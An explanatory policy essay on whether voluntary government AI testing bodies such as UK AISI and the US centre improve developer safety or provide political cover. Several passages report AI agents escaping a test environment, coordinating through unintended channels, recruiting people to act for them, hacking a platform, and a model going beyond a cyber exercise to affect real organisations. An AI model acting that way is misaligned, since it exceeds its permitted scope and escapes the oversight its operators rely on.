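# Do consultation-only oversight bodies make AI developers safer or give them cover?

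## What is a consultation-only oversight body?

A consultation-only oversight body is a public body that examines risky products or activities and advises the people behind them, but cannot compel access, block a product or impose penalties. The best-known examples in AI are two government testing units. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests the most capable AI models, often before release. Its US counterpart does similar work inside the Commerce Department. Originally the US AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

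People disagree about what such bodies achieve. A developer that lets government experts test a model may fix the problems they find, which makes everyone who uses it a little safer. But the developer may also change very little and still use the testing to reassure the public and argue against stricter laws.

The dispute matters because both governments examine frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) mainly by invitation. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, happens when the developer agrees to it. UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They count ten other countries that have since set up similar organisations.

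Events in the summer of 2026 made it look risky to depend on that goodwill. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament about a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. One agent escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Others tried to get real people to act for them. Narayan added that every incident arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. This is only partly reassuring, because if the right precautions were already known, the operators lacked something other than advice. One of those operators was UK AISI,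 which had to stop the activity, investigate and publish its findings.

Politicians and campaigners have since argued over whether the testers need legal powers. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In Washington, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that told Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory independent audits.

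The British government has so far declined to go that way. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent researchers' access to advanced models before release to be an established requirement, comparable to safety assessment in aviation and medicines. A day later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to require independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the firms are mostly in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it legislated alone. Ministers would rather seek international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime, the Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), described Burnham as asking the companies to be transparent and "offering" them UK AISI's expertise,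 which a regulator would not usually have to do.

### The powers it lacks

Consultation-only oversight bodies are defined by what they cannot do, mostly because the work looks much the same whoever does it. Researchers at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, analyse the results and share them with the public, which is fairly similar to what an AI testing institute does with a model. But the same agency then prescribes national standards for cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI testing, which it describes as very different.

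The UK government stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Three years later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but listed what voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of safety differ. The last of these is the most revealing, because the tester's lack of power matters only when the tester thinks a model is unsafe and the developer, who decides whether to release it, disagrees.

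The US centre also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations and listed "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. A 2026 presidential order, EO 14409, added a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, but participation in that is voluntary too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers make models that meet a classified threshold available to the government for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them.

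Five powers distinguish an adviser from a regulator, or one kind of adviser from another. If a body can compel access, it can see the product without the developer's consent. If it can publish, outsiders can judge both the product and the advice. If it can require a reply, the recipient must accept or reject the advice in writing. The other two powers are blocking a product and imposing penalties. The table compares the two AI bodies with three older arrangements. In "prior consultation", a firm must seek advice from a data protection authority before it handles personal data in a high-risk way. In a pre-submission meeting, a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what evidence the agency will want before the company applies to sell a product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes.

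| Body | Compel access | Publish findings | Require a reply | Block a product | Impose penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Yes, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| US centre | No | Yes, but had stopped by November 2026 | No | No | No |
| Data protection authority in prior consultation | Yes | Can issue public opinions; the advice itself goes to the firm | Yes, can demand information | Yes, can ban the processing | Yes, can fine |
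| FDA in a pre-submission meeting | Not at the meeting; can inspect firms under other powers | Not at the meeting; publishes summaries of many later decisions | Not at the meeting; can demand answers once the firm applies | Not at the meeting; can refuse the later application | Not at the meeting; can pursue penalties for breaches of the law |
| NTSB | Yes, after an accident | Yes, and must report | Only from the Secretary of Transportation | No | No |

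The NTSB fits the definition imperfectly. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, which gives it far stronger access than either AI institute has, and US law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Airlines and manufacturers may still ignore its recommendations. The board counts as a consultation-only body because it cannot make anyone act on its advice, but its record does not prove that advice works without powers of access, since it has never needed permission to examine wreckage.

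A body that cannot compel developers relies on its expertise and reputation, so funding and independence matter more to it than to a regulator that can issue fines. UK AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Metreweli put its budget at £80 million a year, against worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. The US centre gets $10 million. It has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the administration could now alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being close to the President could bring it prominence and funds.

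### Advice with and without an enforcer

Two rows of the table, the data protection authority and the FDA, describe consultation stages rather than consultation-only bodies. A consultation stage is a phase of advice run by a regulator that can later refuse the firm's application or punish it. The advice can resemble that of a consultation-only body, and is sometimes friendly and informal, but the firm knows the regulator has these powers.

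European data protection law lets the same authority advise firms and enforce the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires firms to analyze the risks to people in writing before high-risk processing. Under Article 36, a firm must consult the authority if this impact assessment indicates that the processing would pose a high risk without measures to reduce it. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, and "may use any of its powers", including banning the processing.

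This difference limits what anyone can learn about AI from the older schemes. If companies nearly always follow the FDA's advice on how to design a trial, the reason may be that the advice is excellent. It may also be that following it makes approval smoother, in which case companies would ignore the same experts at an institute with no say over the product. Evidence from a consultation stage cannot easily distinguish these explanations, so it is weak support for the claim that advice alone would change what an AI developer does. The comparison is also unfair to the AI institutes, because a firm has good reason to be guarded with an adviser who might later prosecute it, and a body without powers may hear things that a regulator would not.

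A consultation-only body may still work if someone else provides an enforcement backstop, a credible power to act if a firm ignores advice. The NTSB has no such power, but the Federal Aviation Administration can turn one of its recommendations into a binding rule for airlines, and everyone involved knows this. For an AI developer, the body's influence depends on how readily an enforcer could act and how credible that threat is.

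The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of powers to demand access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. A partial legal backstop may be on its way. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had yet to pass at the end of November. Smith (2026), who criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or make them do the testing, and apply sanctions if they refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it more mildly, as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop repeats,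 with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Both accounts may be fair, since ministers have yet to write the details. Even on Smith's reading, though, the clause would reach developers as suppliers to essential services such as energy companies, and Reynolds's remarks in December suggest that the government does not see it as the start of compulsory testing before release.

### Three questions inside one

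Whether a consultation-only body makes an AI developer safer or gives it cover is better treated as three questions with separate answers. Did the firm's conduct change? Did the public learn more than it otherwise would have? Did the firm gain protection?

Conduct covers anything the developer does differently because of the advice, such as repairing a safeguard, delaying a release, or running a test it would have skipped. It is difficult to show that the advice caused the change. Firms that volunteer for testing may already be more careful than firms that stay away. If so, comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute existing differences to the testing (a selection effect). A firm may also adopt the visible forms of oversight, such as a testing agreement or a safety committee, without changing its underlying practice (symbolic compliance). Counting signed agreements or completed evaluations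 cannot distinguish symbolic compliance from a real change in conduct.

Testers and developers can work entirely in private, so the public may not learn what they find. Some of the 40 evaluations that NIST reported were of advanced, unreleased models that outsiders could not examine themselves. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but did not make the text public, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers do publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but the developers choose what to include. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would show others how to do it.

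"Cover" is the legal, political or reputational protection that a firm gains from having consulted, whether or not it became any safer. The most formal kind is a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a firm from liability if it has followed a stated procedure. More often, the firm cites the consultation in a press release or to legislators who are considering a new law. UK AISI refuses to call any system safe, which rules out the most obvious form of cover, a government certificate. But a company can still announce that the government tested its model and let readers infer that the model is safe. Some cover may be worth having. A firm that opened its model to outsiders and fixed the problems they found has earned some credit, and fewer firms might agree to take part if they expected none. Cover becomes a problem when the protection is much greater than the improvement in safety.

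All of these effects can occur in a single case. For example, government testers might find a way past a model's safeguards. The developer fixes the fault, and both sides agree to keep the details confidential. A year later, the developer's lobbyists tell a parliamentary committee that voluntary testing works and no statute is needed. The firm has become safer and gained cover, but the public has learned nothing. If the developer had instead rejected the finding and the testers had published it, the firm's conduct would have stayed the same, but the public would have known more and the consultation would have left the firm exposed. These outcomes are hard to weigh against each other because they differ so much in size. The repair improves one model, while a law that never passes would have applied to every developer in the country for years.

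## How can advice without penalties change a firm's conduct, or excuse it?

A developer that ignores government testers pays no fine and loses no licence. If it acts on their advice, it does so because of something it already wants or fears.

### Why a firm might act on advice

Advice can change a developer's conduct by revealing a flaw it did not know about. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a company that learns of a flaw in its safeguards would usually rather fix it than let criminals find it. No threat is necessary if the repair is cheap and the flaw would hurt the company itself. Advice does much less when the developer already knows about the problem and has decided to accept it.

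Executives also care what people think of them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on interviews with executives of large companies that had been through scandals over alleged wrongdoing. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives regarded their own reputations and their companies' as priceless. A body that cannot fine a firm can therefore still hurt it by publishing what it finds. If the body advises in private, most of that pressure disappears.

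Some firms follow expensive advice even when they have little to fear from ignoring it. Braithwaite and his colleagues went out with nursing home inspectors and found that profit-making homes quite often agreed to expensive changes, even where the authorities never prosecuted. Managers explained that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. This is probably the best evidence that persuasion can work alone, although the same fieldwork also found plenty of talk about responsibility that led to nothing. The inspectors also had an advantage over an AI institute, because they could point to a legal standard that the home was breaching, and managers gave the law as a reason for complying.

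Advice can also strengthen the people inside a firm who already wanted the change. One nursing home administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused a repair as too expensive, and ask the inspector to insist on it. An AI company's safety team could use a government test result in much the same way, since executives may find it harder to dismiss than an internal memo. But the safety directors expected head office to pay because the inspector could insist on the repair, while an AI institute can support the safety team's view but can't require the company to act on it.

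A firm may also change its conduct because it fears a future law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model a contest in which consumers must spend time and money to get a law passed. If firms clean up enough voluntarily, consumers no longer gain enough from a law to campaign for it. The economists also found that American firms cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. An AI developer that fears compulsory testing has the same reason to welcome voluntary testers and act on what they find, as long as it believes the law might come. In Britain that belief presumably weakened in December 2026, when the Business Secretary rejected a testing law, as Business Quarter reported.

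### What an enforcer adds to persuasion

In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, the regulator starts with persuasion, escalates if the firm refuses, and relents if the firm then cooperates. The steps form an "enforcement pyramid": persuasion at the wide base, then a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. Most cases should end at the base, because firms can see the penalties they would face if they kept refusing.

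The political scientist John Scholz, whose work the book builds on, illustrated the logic with a factory and a pollution agency. If the factory cooperates with a lenient agency, it spends $2 million and removes 100 tons of sulphur from the air. If it cheats the lenient agency, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the agency turns strict and the factory keeps evading, the factory spends $3 million and removes 75 tons. So cheating saves $1 million at first but costs an extra $1 million in every later round of conflict, which gives the factory good reason to cooperate if it expects to deal with the agency for years. But a consultation-only body can never turn strict, so a factory that cares only about money would cheat it every time.

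Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion alone leaves a regulator with no way to deal with firms that exploit it. But they think most firms don't exploit it, and that an agency loses those firms' goodwill if it treats them as if they do. Punishment is also expensive, and a very punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines.

The evidence for the pyramid as a whole is thinner than its fame suggests. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky identified a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. It included the central bank, which could take over banks, and drug regulators, who could keep a product off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but concede that the data could not show whether the agencies achieved their goals better than others. The study does show that regulators with a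 gentle approach often have severe powers available.

A severe penalty at the top of the pyramid also matters less if there are no milder ones below it. A regulator that can punish a television station only by closing it will almost never do so, and the station knows this. A government that could ban a frontier model but do nothing milder would have the same problem, because millions of customers might depend on the model and ministers would hesitate. Modest fines, or a power to order a second test, might give advisers more influence than a ban.

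### How consultation becomes an excuse

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy whether or not the procedures work. When the official structure gets in the way of daily business, organisations keep it on paper but work as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection becomes ceremonial, often with the help of accrediting bodies and government agencies, which find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to check them.

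Meyer and Rowan expect this most where outsiders struggle to judge the product, and AI safety fits that description well. Completed evaluations are easy to count, but the harms and the acceptable risks still need to be defined, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts first in its list of gaps in British policy. Until they are defined, a developer can pass through a testing programme without anyone being able to say what standard it met. Meyer and Rowan do not regard all ceremony as fraud, though, because people who have publicly committed to a procedure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Even an agreement that a firm signs for show might therefore do some good.

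Symbolic compliance can also reduce a firm's liability. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to the Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Organizations and Law*, which summarizes her 1992 article. Many adopted antidiscrimination policies and grievance procedures. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of these policies and procedures. They did so most when plaintiffs had little power or when the judge had to rule on something the court could not observe. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes a loop in which companies decide what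 the law looks like in practice and courts learn it from them.

A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care over a model would face a similar difficulty, and would be tempted to use a government test as a shortcut. The habit extends well beyond employment law. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, lists environmental, securities and health care law among the American fields that reduce or remove liability for firms with "effective" internal compliance structures, and finds little evidence that the structures prevent misconduct.

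Consultation may also delay a binding law, because firms that fear one behave better, which weakens the demand for it. In the model that Maxwell and colleagues describe, the firm needs to offer only enough to dissuade campaigners from lobbying, which may be far less than a law would have required. The public is not always worse off, since it saves the cost of campaigning. But a firm can withdraw a voluntary measure much more easily than it can escape a statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample. It gives the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic revised without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies.

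Finally, the firm may capture the adviser, meaning that the adviser serves the firm's interests instead of the public's. The Australian study found that agencies were more cooperative when they dealt with a small number of companies in one industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and recruited from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions encourage capture as well as cooperation. An AI institute works repeatedly with a handful of developers and needs people with rare skills that those developers also want.

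It also needs the developers' permission. Kelly (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might not give UK AISI their new models. A tester worried about losing access has a motive to go easy on the developers, whether or not it does. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, argues that moneyed interests will capture regulation unless third parties take part. In the 1992 book, taking part means that a public interest group gets the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue, none of which confidential testing offers outsiders.

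### A worked example

Suppose a developer knows about a flaw and cares only about money. It fixes the flaw if the fix costs less than its expected loss, which is the chance that the flaw comes to light multiplied by what the firm would then lose. With an invented 5% chance and $100 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so the same test would lead the developer to pay for a $2 million fix but not a $10 million one.

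| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of exposure | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | $2m fix? | $10m fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside testing | 5% | $100m | $5m | Yes | No |
| Testers publish their findings | 30% | $100m | $30m | Yes | Yes |
| Having been tested softens the blame | 5% | $30m | $1.5m | No | No |
| Both of these | 30% | $30m | $9m | Yes | No |

Publication makes the expensive fix worthwhile. If the testing stays private but the firm can plead that it consulted the experts, the firm stops making even the cheap fix, which it would have made with no testers at all. In the last row, where the testing is published and the firm can also make that plea, the $10 million repair is not quite worthwhile. With the loss down to $30 million, the chance of exposure would have to exceed one in three before the firm paid for it.

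The example assumes that the firm already knew about the flaw. When testers discover a new one, even a well-protected firm will fix it if the repair costs less than $1.5 million, so a testing programme could produce many small repairs while discouraging larger ones. The example also counts only the firm's own losses, so the developer has no extra reason to fix a flaw that would cost the public $500 million unless it would bear some of that cost.

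### What "tested by a government institute" tells an outsider

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 models are safe. If every participant is allowed to say, truthfully, that a government institute tested its model, and the testing changes nothing, a customer who reads this should still think the model has an 80% chance of being safe.

If the institute withholds the label from 60% of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones, 12 of the 20 unsafe models go without it. That leaves 88 labelled models, of which 80, or about 91%, are safe. The label is now useful evidence of safety because some developers of unsafe models failed to get it.

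The figure can also rise because developers fix their models. If they repair half of the unsafe models after testing, 90 of the 100 are safe, though all 100 carry the label. The customer sees the same label either way and cannot tell whether any model was repaired. Even without repairs, the selection effect could raise the figure if careless developers avoid testing. Because UK AISI never declares a model safe, the news that it tested one resembles the label that every model gets. An outsider needs to know what the testers found and what the developer did about it.

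### Telling safer conduct from cover

Small repairs are poor evidence that a firm takes advice seriously, because a firm that wanted only cover would also make some. The following observations are better evidence of which is true.

| What to look for | If advice makes the firm safer | If the firm mainly gains cover |
|---|---|---|
| Changes before release | The developer fixes specific faults that the testers found, and a retest confirms it | The system card mentions the test but no resulting change |
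| Published bad news | Testers or developers report serious faults, including unsolved ones | The public hears that a test took place, or hears only good results |
| Costly advice | The developer delays the release, retrains the model or drops a feature | The developer makes cheap fixes and launches on schedule |
| Access after criticism | The testers get the next model on equal or better terms | The developer restricts access or finds a more agreeable tester |
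| Public claims | The developer explains what the testers did not examine | The developer cites the test as general proof of safety |
| A fading threat of law | Safety work continues | Safety work shrinks |

How firms respond to advice that would hurt their business deserves the most weight, but it is also the hardest evidence to observe, because a developer may have delayed a model for commercial reasons and credited the testers afterwards. A dated finding followed by a dated change that the developer had not already planned would largely settle whether the advice caused the change. Silence about findings is weaker evidence that a firm is using the body as cover, because some secrecy is justified, though testers can usually say that a serious fault exists without giving the details.

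In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described UK AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. If ministers keep refusing to legislate, Britain will be a rough test of the last row. Developers who valued the advice for its own sake will probably keep sending their models and acting on the results. If developers gradually stop, the earlier repairs were still real, but fear of a law was probably a major reason for them.

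## How does voluntary government testing of AI models work, and who controls access?

A developer that lets government testers examine an unreleased AI model has a large say in which version they get, how long they have it and what happens if they find a problem. In 2026 the White House began to influence whether British testers could access new American models.

### From agreement to release

Testing starts with an agreement. Britain has relied on a political understanding that developers reached with governments in 2023, while the US centre signs agreements with individual companies.

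The developer then gives the testers access to the model, at its most basic through the public interface that customers use. The customer version refuses many dangerous requests, so if it declines to help with a cyberattack, the testers learn that a safeguard worked but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. Developers therefore frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

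Anthropic releases some models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

UK AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI deliberately left the internet connected, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Testers using the public version might not have seen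 this, because the safeguards could have stopped the hacking early. But the incident also gives developers a defensible reason to hesitate before sharing a model without safeguards.

The deepest access includes internal documents and conversations with staff. The best public description comes from a private evaluator, METR (2026), which assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, in which it could read the model's reasoning. A government institute may get better terms. NIST has said that its agreements support "information-sharing", but it has not said which documents developers hand over.

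The tests cover selected dangers rather than safety in general, so testers can learn little about a model's biological weapons risk from a reassuring result on hacking. The US centre concentrates on capabilities that affect national security, and its agreements are also meant to help the government understand how the US is doing in the international AI race. UK AISI evaluates what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them.

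After testing, the testers report to the developer, usually in private. The developer decides whether to fix anything, delay the release or go ahead without changes. Evaluators from several US agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. For one system card, METR drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

### Britain's access since Bletchley

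Britain set up its institute around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where developers agreed to submit new models for testing before release. A 2024 report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, summarised in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons. Public naming was a modest sanction, but about the strongest available without a new law.

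Access then seems to have improved, and by 2026 pre-release testing was routine enough that one exception made the news. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described it as the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Mythos 5.1 was an important model for British testers to miss. Anthropic released it on 1 September and reported that it and Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The testers could presumably use Fable 5.1, like anyone else, but its safeguards would interfere with the most important tests.

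A likely explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) recounts the story in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't certain that the request explains the missing model. But when the company launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners.

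Anthropic had good reason to take a request from Washington seriously. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Stan's article, the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports, perhaps about the same episode, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the American government can make a developer obey, but in these cases it used that power to control who could have a model and left safety testing voluntary.

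The White House then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that because of Washington's request, UK AISI lost access for 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, and UK AISI had permanently lost the chance to test that model before release. The reversal permits the companies to share their models but doesn't require them to.

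Cavanaugh and Camilleri take this as a sign that the companies' goodwill is no longer certain. But the companies are not solely to blame. Anthropic was hardly hostile to oversight, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling on governments to "pace the frontier" that same month. Even a developer that supports oversight can withhold a model if its own government asks it to.

This also complicates the warning from Reynolds, the Business Secretary, that Britain could lose access to American technology if it legislated alone, because British testers had already lost early access to an American model without any such law. Reynolds could fairly reply that a law might not have helped in September, since Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request.

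Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should prepare to depend less on early access to models. They point to Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, which several other national institutes already use, including the American one. Such tools make testing cheaper for everyone, but they don't give British testers access to unreleased models.

### America's agreements

The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers.

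In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as the industry's main government contact for testing and research. Agreements in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan, but did not say which terms had changed. These arrangements are evidently easy for a new government to rewrite and for a company to leave.

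The total NIST gave at the time, more than 40 evaluations, covers work done before and after release, so it does not show how often the centre evaluated a model while the developer could still easily change it. NIST also did not announce how much notice developers must give before a launch, or how much time the testers get.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned a ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the final version allows 30. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation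 and Cybersecurity*.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a new category, the "covered frontier model". Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

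Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer can offer one week and still take part. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, on a date the developer chooses. There may be more time before the public release, but the order doesn't guarantee any. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss risks if it is too short, its criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to join.

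Trump's order also bars agencies from reading its section on testing as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so they cannot use it to make developers get approval before a release. Agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them. If testers found something alarming, the government would therefore have to persuade the developer to hold the model back or find a different legal basis for stopping the release.

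Developers still have reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) advise companies that they could face criticism for refusing if a released model later harmed national security. Taft's lawyers expect that participation may become an industry norm and that the classified tests may influence what the government buys. These incentives encourage developers to participate but do much less to make them act on what the testers find.

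The White House has kept the resulting framework private, so its contents are known mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which lets testers examine nearly the same product that customers will get. But a developer with a finished model and a launch date has little time for an expensive repair and a strong commercial reason to avoid one.

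The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Government testers can examine these models after release without asking permission. NIST reported that the US centre evaluated one, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. But once a model is released, its developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw or fix a closed model. Testing before release is therefore arguably more valuable for open models, and leaving them out looks like a serious gap.

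| Arrangement | What testers can get | What the developer decides | What remains unpublished or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's voluntary access | New models before release | Whether to share, in what form, and when to release | Any minimum testing time |
| US agreements of August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | Whether to act on findings, and when to release | Changes made when NIST renegotiated them |
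| US agreements of May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Whether to act on findings, and when to release | Notice before launch and length of testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Whether to take part, for how long, and what to do afterwards | The framework itself and the classified threshold |

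The administration has since moved slightly towards mandatory rules. In September Trump was still asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reported. On 9 October his AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The government would then learn of failures after they happen, but testers would still have no right to examine a model beforehand.

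### Money, leadership and independence

American testers are better placed than British ones to get American models, but they have much less money and less control over their own institution. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. A small budget affects the quality of access as well as the amount of testing, because an institute that cannot afford to run many tests of its own has to rely more on the developer's results, as METR did with Mythos 5.1.

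OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This could mean that the company finds the testing useful, that it prefers a well-funded adviser to a regulator, or both.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted only a few months, and NIST director Arvind Raman then became acting head as well, according to CyberScoop. Developers negotiating access have had to deal with an institution whose leadership and priorities might change before their next model is ready.

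Meanwhile, control has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The plan is consistent with the informal reporting to the White House that former officials described in November.

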